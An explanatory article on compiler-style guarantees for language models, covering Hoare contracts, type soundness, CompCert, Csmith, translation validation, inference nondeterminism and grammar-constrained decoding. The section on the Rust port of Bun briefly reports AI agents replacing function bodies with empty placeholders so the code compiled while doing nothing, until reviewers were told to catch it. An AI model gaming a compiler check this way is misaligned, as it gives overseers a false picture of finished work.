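# Compiler-style guarantees for large language models and the formal verification of neural networks

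## What a guarantee is and how a language model produces its output

A compiler translates the source code a programmer writes into instructions a machine can execute. Most compilers first check the source code and reject programs that break the language's rules, so a program that compiles is guaranteed to have certain properties. A few compilers, such as CompCert for the language C, also come with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, that generates text piece by piece. People use these models to write programs, answer questions and operate other software, but the models' output comes with no comparable guarantee. The field of formal verification tries to provide one by proving mathematically that a program or neural network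 has a stated property.

### Contracts and types

Before anyone can prove a property, someone has to write a specification, which is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what a program, a model or an output must satisfy. For a single function, this is usually a contract, made up of a precondition that must hold before the function runs and a postcondition that must then hold when it finishes. In division of non-negative whole numbers, for example, the precondition is that the divisor y is not zero. The postcondition is that the function returns a quotient q and a remainder r such that x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. For 17 divided by 5, the only valid result is q = 3 and r = 2.

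Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* used nearly this example to show how to prove such a statement from the program's text alone. His program divides by repeated subtraction. It sets r to x and q to 0, then subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q while y is no larger than r. The proof relies on the equation x = r + y × q, which is true at the start because r equals x and q is 0. Each pass through the loop keeps it true, because r decreases by y and y × q increases by the same amount. The loop ends only when r is smaller than y. The proof covers every pair of numbers, which testing cannot do in practice.

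Hoare's theorem has no precondition, so it includes the case y = 0, where the loop subtracts nothing and runs forever. The theorem still holds in that case because his notation covers only programs that finish. A user who wants to be sure of getting an answer needs a precondition that excludes a zero divisor, plus a separate proof that the loop ends.

Bertrand Meyer built the idea into the programming language Eiffel. In *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), he compared the arrangement to hiring a courier. The customer hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier owes nothing. In software, the contract determines which code is at fault for a failure. For a division function, a call with a zero divisor is a bug in the calling code, while a wrong quotient from valid inputs is a bug in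 the function itself.

Contracts can also be too weak. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models write postconditions, includes a postcondition for a function that finds the largest number in a non-empty list. It requires the returned value to be in the list and to be at least as large as every element. If it had only the first requirement, a function could pass by returning any element, and if it had only the second, by returning a number larger than anything in the list. A good postcondition is useful even when nobody attempts a proof, since a tester can run the function on any input and check the result against it.

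Types give a weaker guarantee about many more programs. A type is a label such as "number" or "string of text", and a type checker, usually part of the compiler, works out a type for each expression before the program runs. Type soundness is the guarantee that a program that passes the checker (a "well-typed" program) avoids a defined class of errors, such as adding a number to a string. Milner (1978) proved a theorem of this kind in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* and coined the slogan that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". Robert Harper's textbook chapter *Type Safety* splits the guarantee into two theorems. Preservation means that an expression keeps its type at each step of execution. Progress means that a well-typed expression is either a finished value or can take another step. Together they ensure that a well-typed program never gets "stuck", meaning unfinished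 with no defined next step.

The expression div(3, 0) passes the type checker because both 3 and 0 are numbers, but it has no value. A language designer can make the type system require proof that every divisor is non-zero, but according to Harper's chapter, this is hard to do without rejecting too many programs. More commonly, the language checks for division by zero at run time and turns it into a defined error. Course slides from the University of Washington (2011) give two examples of mistakes that no type system prevents: reversing the branches of a condition and calling the wrong function.

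### Verifiers and what they rest on

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a piece of software meets a specification. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives it three possible answers: the property holds, the property is violated, or unknown. A sound verifier never reports a property as proven when it is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, never answers "unknown".

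Definitions of completeness vary between papers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it answers "true" whenever the property is true. By that definition, as the paper points out, a program that only searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is complete. It is not sound, because the search can miss a counterexample. At the other extreme, a verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless.

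Designers often give up completeness to gain speed. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a program computes x − x. A verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity treats the two x's as unrelated numbers between 0 and 1, and concludes that the result lies between −1 and 1. It therefore cannot confirm that the result is below 0.5, although the result is always 0. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, describes the same tradeoff. The computed bounds enclose the true values, so any property they confirm is true, but loose bounds leave some true properties unproven. Type checkers similarly reject some programs that would have run without trouble.

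Every proof has a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not cover. Hoare acknowledged from the outset that his proofs carry over to a real machine only if the compiler and the hardware behave as his axioms assume. The trusted base also includes the verifier's own code. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides test cases for neural network verifiers because a method that is sound on paper can have bugs in its implementation, and these are hard to spot when nobody can find a counterexample to a false claim. Szász and colleagues examine a further gap between the ideal neural network in the proofs, which computes with real numbers, and the network that people run, which rounds its numbers at every step. The specification must also be correct, since a program proved to meet it can still be wrong if it misstates what the user wanted.

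### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is fixed, commonly at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes softmax for networks that sort inputs into classes. In a language model, softmax produces the next-token distribution, which is the probability of each token coming next.

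The surrounding software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling. It appends the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws the stop token, a special vocabulary entry that marks the end of a response, or until the text reaches a length limit set by the operator. At the limit the text breaks off, perhaps halfway through a function.

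Operators can sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature T before it applies softmax, so a token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T). If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent at a temperature of 1, and about 87, 12 and 2 percent at a temperature of 0.5. At temperature zero, by convention, the software picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

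Softmax on its own never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, because an exponential is always positive. Training can therefore make a misplaced bracket very unlikely, but guaranteeing that none appears requires something outside the network. Constrained decoding serves this purpose by blocking, at each step, the tokens that would break a formal rule. Small risks also add up over a long text. If each token independently had a 99.9 percent chance of being acceptable, a 1,000-token program would have only about a 37 percent chance of being free of errors. Real errors are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration. Temperature zero removes the random draw, but a model whose highest-scoring token is wrong will then tend to make the same mistake every time.

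### Why the division contract does not carry over

A contract for a model asked, in English, to summarise a letter would need a precondition that picks out the valid inputs and fixes what they mean. English has no definition that gives each valid input a meaning, as a programming language does for its programs, and the model accepts any text. The postcondition is no easier to write. Albarghouthi calls proof of full correctness unrealistic for deep learning because nobody can define mathematically what it is to translate English into Hindi correctly, which is why people train a network to do it. Bollig (2026) similarly says in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone who could write down exactly when an image shows a dog would probably not need the network.

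Even with a specification, it would be hard to prove that a language model meets it. Hoare could go through his program line by line because a person had written each line for a reason, but a network's weights come from training, an automatic process that adjusts them to fit examples. Bollig compares two tiny networks of identical shape. The first has weights such as 1, 0 and −1, and a few lines of algebra show that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. Given 3 and 2 it returns 3.049, given 4 and 9 it returns 9.026, and given 4 and 93 it returns 92.79. It seems to approximate the same function, but a reader can't tell from the weights whether it does, or how far off it might be on other inputs, and a language model has vastly more weights than either network.

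The remaining option is to specify part of the behaviour. Albarghouthi's examples include robustness (a small change to the input should not change the output) and safety rules, such as that a collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right when another approaches from the left. For language models, the manageable properties mostly concern form, such as whether the output is a grammatical program or passes a type checker. Some requests do come with a full specification; for example, someone who asks for a division function can attach the postcondition.

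A language model can violate a contract attached to it. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, wraps every call to a language model in preconditions and postconditions in Meyer's style. When a check fails, the software adds the error message to a new prompt and calls the model again, up to a set number of times. If the attempts run out, the system can still return the raw output. Success is measured as the share of N independent runs in which every condition passes. Meyer treated a failed postcondition as evidence of a bug to fix, whereas this layer treats it as an ordinary event that occurs at some rate. Leoveanu-Condrei leaves formal guarantees for the layer to future work.

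### Where a check can sit

A check can apply to the weights, the generation process, the finished output, or an action before it runs. These checks give quite different assurances, as the request for a division function shows.

A proof about the weights is completed before anyone uses the model and covers every input in a stated set. For the division function, it would have to show that the model returns correct code for every phrasing of the request, but nobody has a formal description of that set of phrasings. These proofs therefore cover input sets that can be described mathematically, such as all small changes to one image.

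A check that runs during generation can enforce a rule only if it can determine, from the text written so far, whether a valid ending still exists. This is easy for matching brackets, but the check usually cannot determine whether a half-written function will divide correctly.

A compiler, a set of tests or a proof checker can check the finished output, which makes it possible to establish Hoare's postcondition. If the system releases only outputs that pass a sound check, every output it releases is certain to have the property, but how often it releases one is still a matter of probability. Leoveanu-Condrei's option of returning the raw output gives up that certainty so that the system always returns an answer.

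The last place matters for agents, which are language models connected to tools so that their text triggers actions, such as making a payment, deleting a file or installing the new division function on a live server. A runtime monitor inspects each proposed action and blocks those that break a rule. It can use facts that the text does not contain, such as the balance of an account. It can block only actions that pass through it.

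Wherever the check takes place, the same four questions help assess a guarantee: which property it concerns, which inputs it covers, whether it is certain or probabilistic, and what it rests on. Certainty can be partial, as some methods are only "probably sound", a term used in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024). The answers for three of the promises above are as follows.

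| | Division proof (Hoare) | Type soundness (*Type Safety*) | Contract layer (Leoveanu-Condrei) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which property | x = r + y × q and r < y, provided the program finishes | The program never gets stuck; division by zero counts as a defined error | Whatever conditions the programmer wrote |
| Over which inputs | All non-negative whole numbers | Every program that passes the checker | The runs in the measurement |
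| Certain or probabilistic | Certain | Certain | Probabilistic |
| Resting on what trust | The axioms, the compiler, the hardware | The type checker's code, the compiler, the hardware | The checking code, and later use resembling the measured runs |

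## What compilers guarantee, and how a model's translations can be checked

Hoare's division proof applies to the running program only if the compiler translates the loop correctly. Semantic preservation is the guarantee that a compiler's output behaves only as the source program allows. It is also the natural standard for language models, which people now use to translate programs into other languages or into faster versions.

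### The theorem behind CompCert

CompCert translates a large subset of C into assembly code, the readable form of machine instructions. Its proof of semantic preservation was written in a proof assistant, software for writing machine-checked proofs. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the first proof of semantic preservation appeared much earlier, in 1967, and covered only the translation of arithmetic expressions.

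Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* defines a program's behaviour before stating the theorem. A behaviour consists of every input and output during the run, plus whether the program finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong when it performs an operation that has no defined meaning, such as reading past the end of an array, which C programmers call undefined behaviour. The notation S ⇓ B means that program S can run with behaviour B.

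The simplest requirement would be that the source program S and the target program T have exactly the same behaviours. Leroy rejects it as too strong. C leaves the order in which a program evaluates parts of an expression open, so a compiler has to pick one order, and T then has fewer behaviours than S. A compiler may also delete a division by zero whose result nobody uses, in which case T avoids a crash that S could have had. He therefore weakens the requirement:

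If S never goes wrong, then for every behaviour B, T ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

In other words, as long as the source has no undefined behaviour, anything the compiled program does is something the source allows. CompCert's source and target languages are deterministic, so each program has exactly one behaviour in a given environment. That makes it enough to prove a statement that runs in the other direction:

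If a compiler successfully translates a source program S into a target program T, written Comp(S) = OK(T), and S executes with observable behavior B, written S ⇓ B, then T also executes with behavior B (T ⇓ B), provided that B is not a case of going wrong. This holds for all S, T and B.

Here Comp(S) = OK(T) means that the compiler accepted S and emitted T. If someone proves that S meets a requirement on its observable behaviour, T meets it too. For example, if a division program prints q and r, and Hoare's method shows that they are correct, the compiled program also prints correct values. CompCert's developers prove the theorem once, and it applies to every program the compiler accepts.

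A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, just as a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound. Leroy leaves it to ordinary testing to determine how many useful programs the compiler accepts. The theorem also does not cover programs that go wrong, or running time, which is not part of a behaviour.

### How the proof works and what it leaves out

CompCert compiles a program in 14 passes, each making a small change, and uses eight intermediate languages. If each pass preserves the program's behaviour, so does the whole chain. Leroy can therefore prove each pass correct separately.

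The proof for a pass is usually a simulation. Leroy defines a relation between the states of the original program and the states of the transformed one, where a state includes the current position in the code and the values in memory. He shows that the two starting states are related, and that whenever the original takes a step from a related state, the transformed program can take matching steps with the same inputs and outputs and end in a related state. Applying this to each step in turn shows that the two programs match for the entire run.

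The difficult part is finding the right relation. For example, a processor has only a few registers, which are its fastest storage slots, while the program at this stage can use any number of temporary variables. The register allocation pass gives each variable r a location φ(r). Leroy requires a variable and its location to have the same value only while the variable is "live", meaning that the program may still use its current value. Requiring this at all times would prevent variables from sharing a register. Suppose the program last reads x on line 3 and first sets y on line 4, and both use register 5. After line 4 the register holds y, so it no longer matches x, but this is harmless because the program never reads x again. With Leroy's relation, the rest of the proof is a routine check of each type of instruction.

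Choosing which variables share a register is a hard search problem, and the method CompCert uses is difficult to prove correct. CompCert therefore leaves the search to unproven code and passes the result to a small checker that Leroy proved correct. If two variables that are live at the same time share a location, the checker rejects the assignment and compilation stops.

Leroy wrote both CompCert and its proof in the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. At the time of his paper, the work came to 42,000 lines and had taken about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14 percent of the lines, the language definitions 10 percent, and the correctness proof 76 percent, or more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. On a small set of test programs, code compiled by CompCert ran 7 percent slower than code compiled by GCC, a widely used C compiler, at GCC's first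 level of optimisation, and 12 percent slower than at its second.

Leroy lists what a user still has to trust:

- the formal definitions of the C subset and of the processor's assembly language
- the unproven parts of the compiler, namely the parser that reads the C text, the assembler and the linker
- the software that turned the Coq development into a program that runs
- Coq itself

He worries least about Coq, because a small kernel rechecks every finished proof, and most about the language definitions. If the proof's definition of C differs from what programmers understand C to be, the theorem applies to a different language from the one they think they are using.

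### What random testing found

GCC and LLVM, the two best-known open-source compiler systems for C, have no proof of semantic preservation. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues explain that nobody had written down exactly when many of these compilers' optimisations are safe, so a verification tool would have nothing to check. They instead spent three years testing compilers with a program called Csmith.

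Csmith generates random C programs, each of which ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the program's variables. A test script compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance. If two compilers produce different checksums, at least one of them has a bug, and with three or more compilers a majority vote usually identifies the faulty one.

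This works only if every program has a single correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and another 52 cases in which a compiler may choose among several results. Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code exist to keep both out of the programs it generates. For example, where arithmetic might overflow, Csmith instead generates a call to a function that guards against overflow.

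Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. A version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation off.

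Csmith also found six bugs in CompCert's unproven front end that led to wrong code. In one, a function that should have returned 1 returned 0 because the front end mishandled a comparison with a negative number. Two more bugs came from the formal definition of the processor's assembly language, which omitted a 16-bit limit on a certain number. CompCert emitted instructions with larger numbers, and the assembler rejected them. All eight bugs were in parts that Leroy had listed as trusted. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the optimising middle of the compiler after about six years of processor time, although every other compiler had bugs there. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover some of the faulty front-end steps.

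The gap in test results has since nearly closed. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1. He found no bugs in CompCert, but the first run exposed one wrong-code bug in GCC and the second exposed none in GCC or in Clang, LLVM's C compiler. CompCert still has the broader guarantee because its theorem covers every program it accepts, whereas a million successful tests are evidence about programs similar to those Csmith generates.

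### Are models different because they are random?

*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 essay by the security company Trail of Bits, argues that compilers, unlike language models, are deterministic and preserve a program's meaning. It therefore rejects the comparison some developers make between the move to language models and the earlier move from assembly to C, when programmers also gave up control for convenience. A model can return different code each time it gets the same request. The request may also be ambiguous, since "add error handling" could mean catching exceptions, returning error codes or writing to a log.

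The essay's main example uses source code as the input, which removes the ambiguity of English. Its author asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate into Python a C function that takes an integer n and returns n + 1. All three produced a Python function that returns n + 1. On most machines, the largest value this type of C integer can hold is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it is undefined behaviour. Python's integers have no upper limit, so for that input the translated function returns 2,147,483,648. The author counts this as a change of meaning that all three models missed.

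The Python version's correctness by the standard of CompCert's theorem depends on which definition of C applies. The official C standard leaves overflow undefined, so semantic preservation does not constrain the translation for the one input that causes it. The two functions agree on all other inputs, so the Python version is correct under that definition. Leroy's C subset gives overflow a definite 32-bit result, so under that definition the Python version is wrong for one input in about four billion.

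The essay concedes that nobody could translate the function exactly without knowing what its programmer expected to happen on overflow. Ordinary compilers lack this information too. Yang and colleagues note that versions of GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler treated x + 1 > x as always true, even though they computed the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. A programmer who relied on wraparound could get unexpected results from any of them. The increment example is therefore weak evidence that models fail where compilers succeed, but it does show that nobody can judge a translation without an agreed definition of the source language.

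The essay has a better example of a model changing a program's meaning. A user ran Vendetect, a tool that finds copied code, and it crashed. Claude blamed a function that calls itself, rewrote it as a loop and submitted the change. Vendetect stopped crashing, but it also stopped producing output because the rewritten function didn't work. The real cause of the crash was a pair of files whose names differed only in capitalisation, on a computer that treats such names as identical. The tool's existing unit tests failed on the new version, so the mistake could be caught without knowing how Claude works.

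Determinism and correctness are separate properties. The Ubuntu version of GCC gave the same wrong answer about 1 and 255 at every level of optimisation. Conversely, a translator that draws its output at random is harmless if a reliable check rejects every bad translation. Determinism still helps developers, because they can reproduce bugs and don't have to retest a translation each time they generate it.

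### Why temperature zero does not give the same answer every time

In practice, a model's output varies even at a temperature of zero, which in principle makes it deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

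The variation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A network's scores come from many sums, and when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

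Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the order changes between runs because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, do many calculations in parallel and add whichever number is ready first. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time, and a language model normally generates text without using any operation in which finishing order matters.

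The cause is other people's traffic. A server processes requests from different users together in batches. To save time, the GPU routines divide up their sums differently depending on the batch size, so the number of people using the service at a given moment affects the rounding in each person's answer.

The researchers rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. One of these is attention, the step in which the network combines information from earlier tokens. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 55, which the team reduced to 42 by improving the attention routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers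 of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, built on this work. The output can still change with a different GPU, a new software version or an update to the model.

The variation in the Feynman answers also had little to do with correctness. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and then differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

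### Checking each translation instead of the translator

Translation validation checks each translation for equivalence without proving anything about the translator. A validator takes the source S and the output T and returns "true" only if it can establish that T preserves the meaning of S. Leroy shows how to turn any unproven compiler into a verified one by adding a validator that has its own correctness proof. The combined compiler runs the unproven one, passes its output to the validator, and releases T only if the validator returns "true". Otherwise it reports an error. Every program it releases has the same guarantee as CompCert's output.

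This argument doesn't depend on how the translator works, so the translator can be a language model. A random translator may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, but that affects only how often the system releases a translation. CompCert already works this way when it uses unproven code to assign variables to registers and then checks the result.

No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so every sound validator must reject or give up on some correct translations. Most validators have not themselves been proved correct, so their code is part of the trusted base.

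Alive2 is a validator for LLVM's intermediate representation, the internal language into which Clang translates C before optimising it. Alive2 turns the old and new versions of a piece of code into logical formulas. An automatic solver called Z3 then searches for an input for which the new version does something the old version does not allow. If Z3 shows that no such input exists, the translation is correct. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample. If it runs out of time or memory, the check is inconclusive.

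Loops are a problem for this method because they can run any number of times. Alive2 unrolls each loop, replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body, and compares the resulting programs. Its proofs therefore cover only that many repetitions, and it can miss an error that first appears in a later one.

### GPT-4's loops under a prover

Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, used Alive2 to check loops that GPT-4 had vectorised, or rewritten to process several array elements at once, in this case eight. Compilers do this automatically only when they can establish that the steps of a loop do not interfere with one another, and their analysis is often too imprecise to tell. In one test loop, each step changes one array element and reads the next. GCC, Clang and Intel's compiler did not vectorise it. GPT-4's version saved the old values before changing anything, and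 it ran about twice as fast as the code from Intel's compiler and about eight times as fast as GCC's.

The test set contained 149 loops. For each one, the system prompted GPT-4 for a vectorised version, ran both versions on random arrays and compared the results. If the results differed, or if the new code failed to compile, it returned the error to GPT-4 and prompted it again, up to ten times. Alive2 then checked the versions that had passed.

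| Verdict on the 149 loops | After tests on random arrays | After Alive2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proven equivalent | 0 | 57 (38 percent) |
| Shown to be wrong | 24 | 61 (41 percent) |
| Undecided | 125 | 31 (21 percent) |

Alive2 showed that 37 of the 125 versions that passed the tests, or 30 percent, were wrong (middle row). In one case, the original loop reads from an array called c only when a certain condition is false, while GPT-4's version reads eight elements of c every time. The extra reads can cause undefined behaviour that never occurs in the original, and the random tests did not reveal it.

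For the 57 proofs, Taneja and colleagues compared one pass through the vectorised loop with the matching eight steps of the original. They assumed that the number of steps is a multiple of eight and that different arrays do not overlap in memory. For nested loops, they checked that the outer loops had the same text and compared only the inner ones.

A pair of programs from the paper shows why these conditions matter. The original sets a[i] to b[i] + 1 for each i below n, and the vectorised version does the same in groups of eight. If n is 10, the vectorised version processes 16 elements and overwrites six that it should leave unchanged. If the arrays overlap so that b[i] is the same memory cell as a[i−1], each step of the original depends on the result of the previous step. The vectorised version reads eight old values before writing any, so it gets a different answer. In contract terms,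 both conditions are preconditions, which the programmer using the code must ensure.

The shares in the table reflect both the model and the prover. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one would probably write more correct loops. The undecided cases depend more on the checking tools, since they include timeouts, lack of memory and functions that Alive2 does not model. Taneja and colleagues got 31 of the 57 proofs by simplifying the questions they gave Alive2, which left fewer cases undecided. When a proof fails, a system built this way can keep the original loop, so the program gives the same results without the speedup.

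### A million lines without a proof

In May 2026, Claude did a much larger translation when it rewrote Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, in Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Its creator, Sumner, describes the project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He was tired of crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked at once, and the port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and has owned Bun since December 2025, and most of what is known about the port comes from him.

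He chose a close, file-by-file translation so that the Rust code would look like the Zig code. First, he and Claude wrote a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust patterns. For each piece of work, one copy of Claude wrote the code and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

The Rust compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which Claude worked through one component at a time. At first Claude replaced the contents of some functions with empty placeholders, so they compiled but no longer did anything. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. A reviewer also caught code that compiled but released memory while a C library was still using it. Rust's compiler cannot check what happens inside a C library, and about 4 percent of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe",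 where some of the compiler's checks do not apply.

The main evidence that the new program behaves like the old one is Bun's test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, so the same ones could run on both versions. On one of the Linux systems, the suite has 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code once the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests removed or skipped. He also read much, but not all, of the code, comparing the two versions side by side. After the merge, the team added security reviews and continuous testing of Bun's parsers with random inputs. Sumner reports no equivalence proof or use of a translation validator.

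The port introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. According to Sumner, most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. For example, Zig always runs the expression inside an assertion, but the Rust version used a form of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds. One such assertion contained a call that added a file to the list Bun uses to update web pages during development, so the feature worked in test builds but broke in some cases in released ones. In another regression, the Rust code crashed on text with an odd number of bytes, where the Zig code had ignored the last byte.

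These are failures of semantic preservation, and both the tests and the reviewers missed them. A validator that knew the exact meaning of both languages could in principle have caught them, but none of the validators described here has handled a program close to this size. Alive2 left a fifth of GPT-4's loops undecided, even though those were short functions, while Bun runs many tasks at once and calls large C and C++ libraries. Exact equivalence was also not quite the goal, since by Sumner's count the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. Semantic preservation allows a translation to remove a crash caused by misused memory, because the old program's behaviour was already undefined at that point. It does not allow a translation to correct the colour of a help message, because that changes defined behaviour.

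The new version nevertheless went into wide use through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which has included it since June 2026. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10 percent faster on Linux, but that hardly anyone noticed any other change. Willison (2026) described a way to confirm from the outside that Claude Code contains the new version, and noted in July that Bun had so far offered it only as a preview.

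## Forcing output to fit a grammar

The checks in the previous section compared a new program with an old one. An answer to a request in English usually has no such reference, but its form is often easy to specify, and software can enforce that form while the model generates text. The most common case is JSON, a format in which programs exchange data as named fields. The answer to 17 divided by 5, for example, could be {"q": 3, "r": 2}. A JSON Schema describes the acceptable objects in a way that software can check. For division, it could require exactly two fields, q and r, each holding a whole number. Developers want this guarantee because another program usually reads the output, and a missing bracket or an introductory "Here is your answer" can make that program fail.

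### How masking works

A constrainer is the program that decides which tokens to block. It first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text from smaller parts. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes a conversion in which an object becomes a chain of rules, an array becomes a rule that can repeat, and a choice between types becomes a list of alternatives. The constrainer then turns the grammar into an automaton, which is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each state determines which characters may come next and which state each one leads to. Because JSON objects can contain other objects, the automaton also needs a stack, a list of the objects still open.

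Each step of generation then works as follows:

1. The constrainer moves the automaton forward over the newest token.
2. It finds every token that would keep the text completable, meaning that at least one valid ending would still exist.
3. The network computes its scores, and the software sets the score of every other token to minus infinity.
4. Softmax turns minus infinity into a probability of exactly zero and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
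5. The software draws a token from those that remain.

Suppose the text so far is `{"q":`. The model gives the token "3" a probability of 0.6, "three" 0.3, and "4" and the minus sign 0.05 each. The schema requires an integer, so the constrainer blocks "three". The remaining probabilities add up to 0.7, and dividing each by that total gives "3" about 86 percent and the other two about 7 percent each.

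The proof that this works resembles Hoare's proof for his division loop. The empty text is completable as long as the schema accepts at least one object, and every step keeps the text completable. The constrainer allows the stop token only when the text is a valid object, so any response that ends with the stop token satisfies the schema. The proof does not depend on any facts about the network, so it holds for every prompt and every set of weights.

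### Tokens and grammar symbols do not line up

A grammar describes JSON in symbols such as a brace, a field name or a number, but one token can contain several of these symbols or only part of one. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma et al., 2026) gives the example of a token containing two closing braces. The first brace closes an inner object and the second closes the object around it, which is allowed only if the outer object already has all its required fields. The constrainer therefore can't determine whether this token is valid by checking the inner object alone.

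*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem. In a small language for operations on bits, a model may write the operator "bvand" in pieces. After "bv", three operators are still possible, but a parser that reads only whole symbols has not advanced past the opening parenthesis. The constrainer must therefore also track the unfinished symbol.

The simplest solution is to run every token in the vocabulary through the automaton, character by character, at every step. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a response of 1,000 tokens, that means 100 million checks.

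Blocking a token can also change what an answer means. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which the correct answer is 89000 and a model starts to write "89,000". A number in JSON cannot contain a comma, so the constrainer blocks the comma after "89". The model then has to continue without it, which it would rarely have done unconstrained, and it may write 890000.

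### How engines keep the overhead low

XGrammar, an open-source engine that SGLang and other serving programs use, does most of the checking in advance. For each position in the grammar, it stores which tokens are always valid and which never are (Li, Dong and colleagues, *XGrammar-2*, 2026). During generation, it checks only the few tokens whose validity depends on the surrounding structure, such as the double brace.

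This preparation takes time, which matters for agents because each request can offer the model a different set of tools, each with its own schema. In tests by Li and colleagues, XGrammar took more than a second to compile such a grammar. Their new version took about 10 milliseconds because it prepares most positions only when generation first reaches them and reuses parts that grammars share. With models of up to 8 billion weights, the total time for a function call was at most 6 percent longer than without constraints.

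Another engine, llguidance, computes its masks during generation and needs almost no preparation. Li and colleagues measured about 250 microseconds per token for one tool-calling format and more than 1,000 for another. Guidance, a framework from the same developers, can make generation faster than it would be without constraints. Where the schema allows only one continuation, such as a required field name, it inserts the text without running the network. On schemas for function calls, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token with Guidance and 15.4 without any constraint. Outlines, an older engine that converts schemas into regular expressions, took 30.3 milliseconds per token after 3.5 seconds of compilation.

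Some masks can take far longer to compute than the median. In a test on a subset of the database language SQL, *GRID* (2026) reports a median of 72 microseconds per mask for XGrammar with one tokenizer, but a tenth of the masks took 7.5 milliseconds or more. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that existing engines have much higher overhead for programming languages than for JSON schemas. Its method computed masks up to 700 times faster than the best of those engines on complex programming languages, and up to 30 times faster on JSON.

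### What the guarantee covers

If the constrainer implements the schema correctly and the response ends with the stop token, the response satisfies the schema. Like Hoare's theorem, this guarantee covers only runs that finish. A response cut off at the length limit, perhaps inside a string, is not valid JSON. Masking can't rule this out, because the model can extend a string forever if the schema doesn't limit its length.

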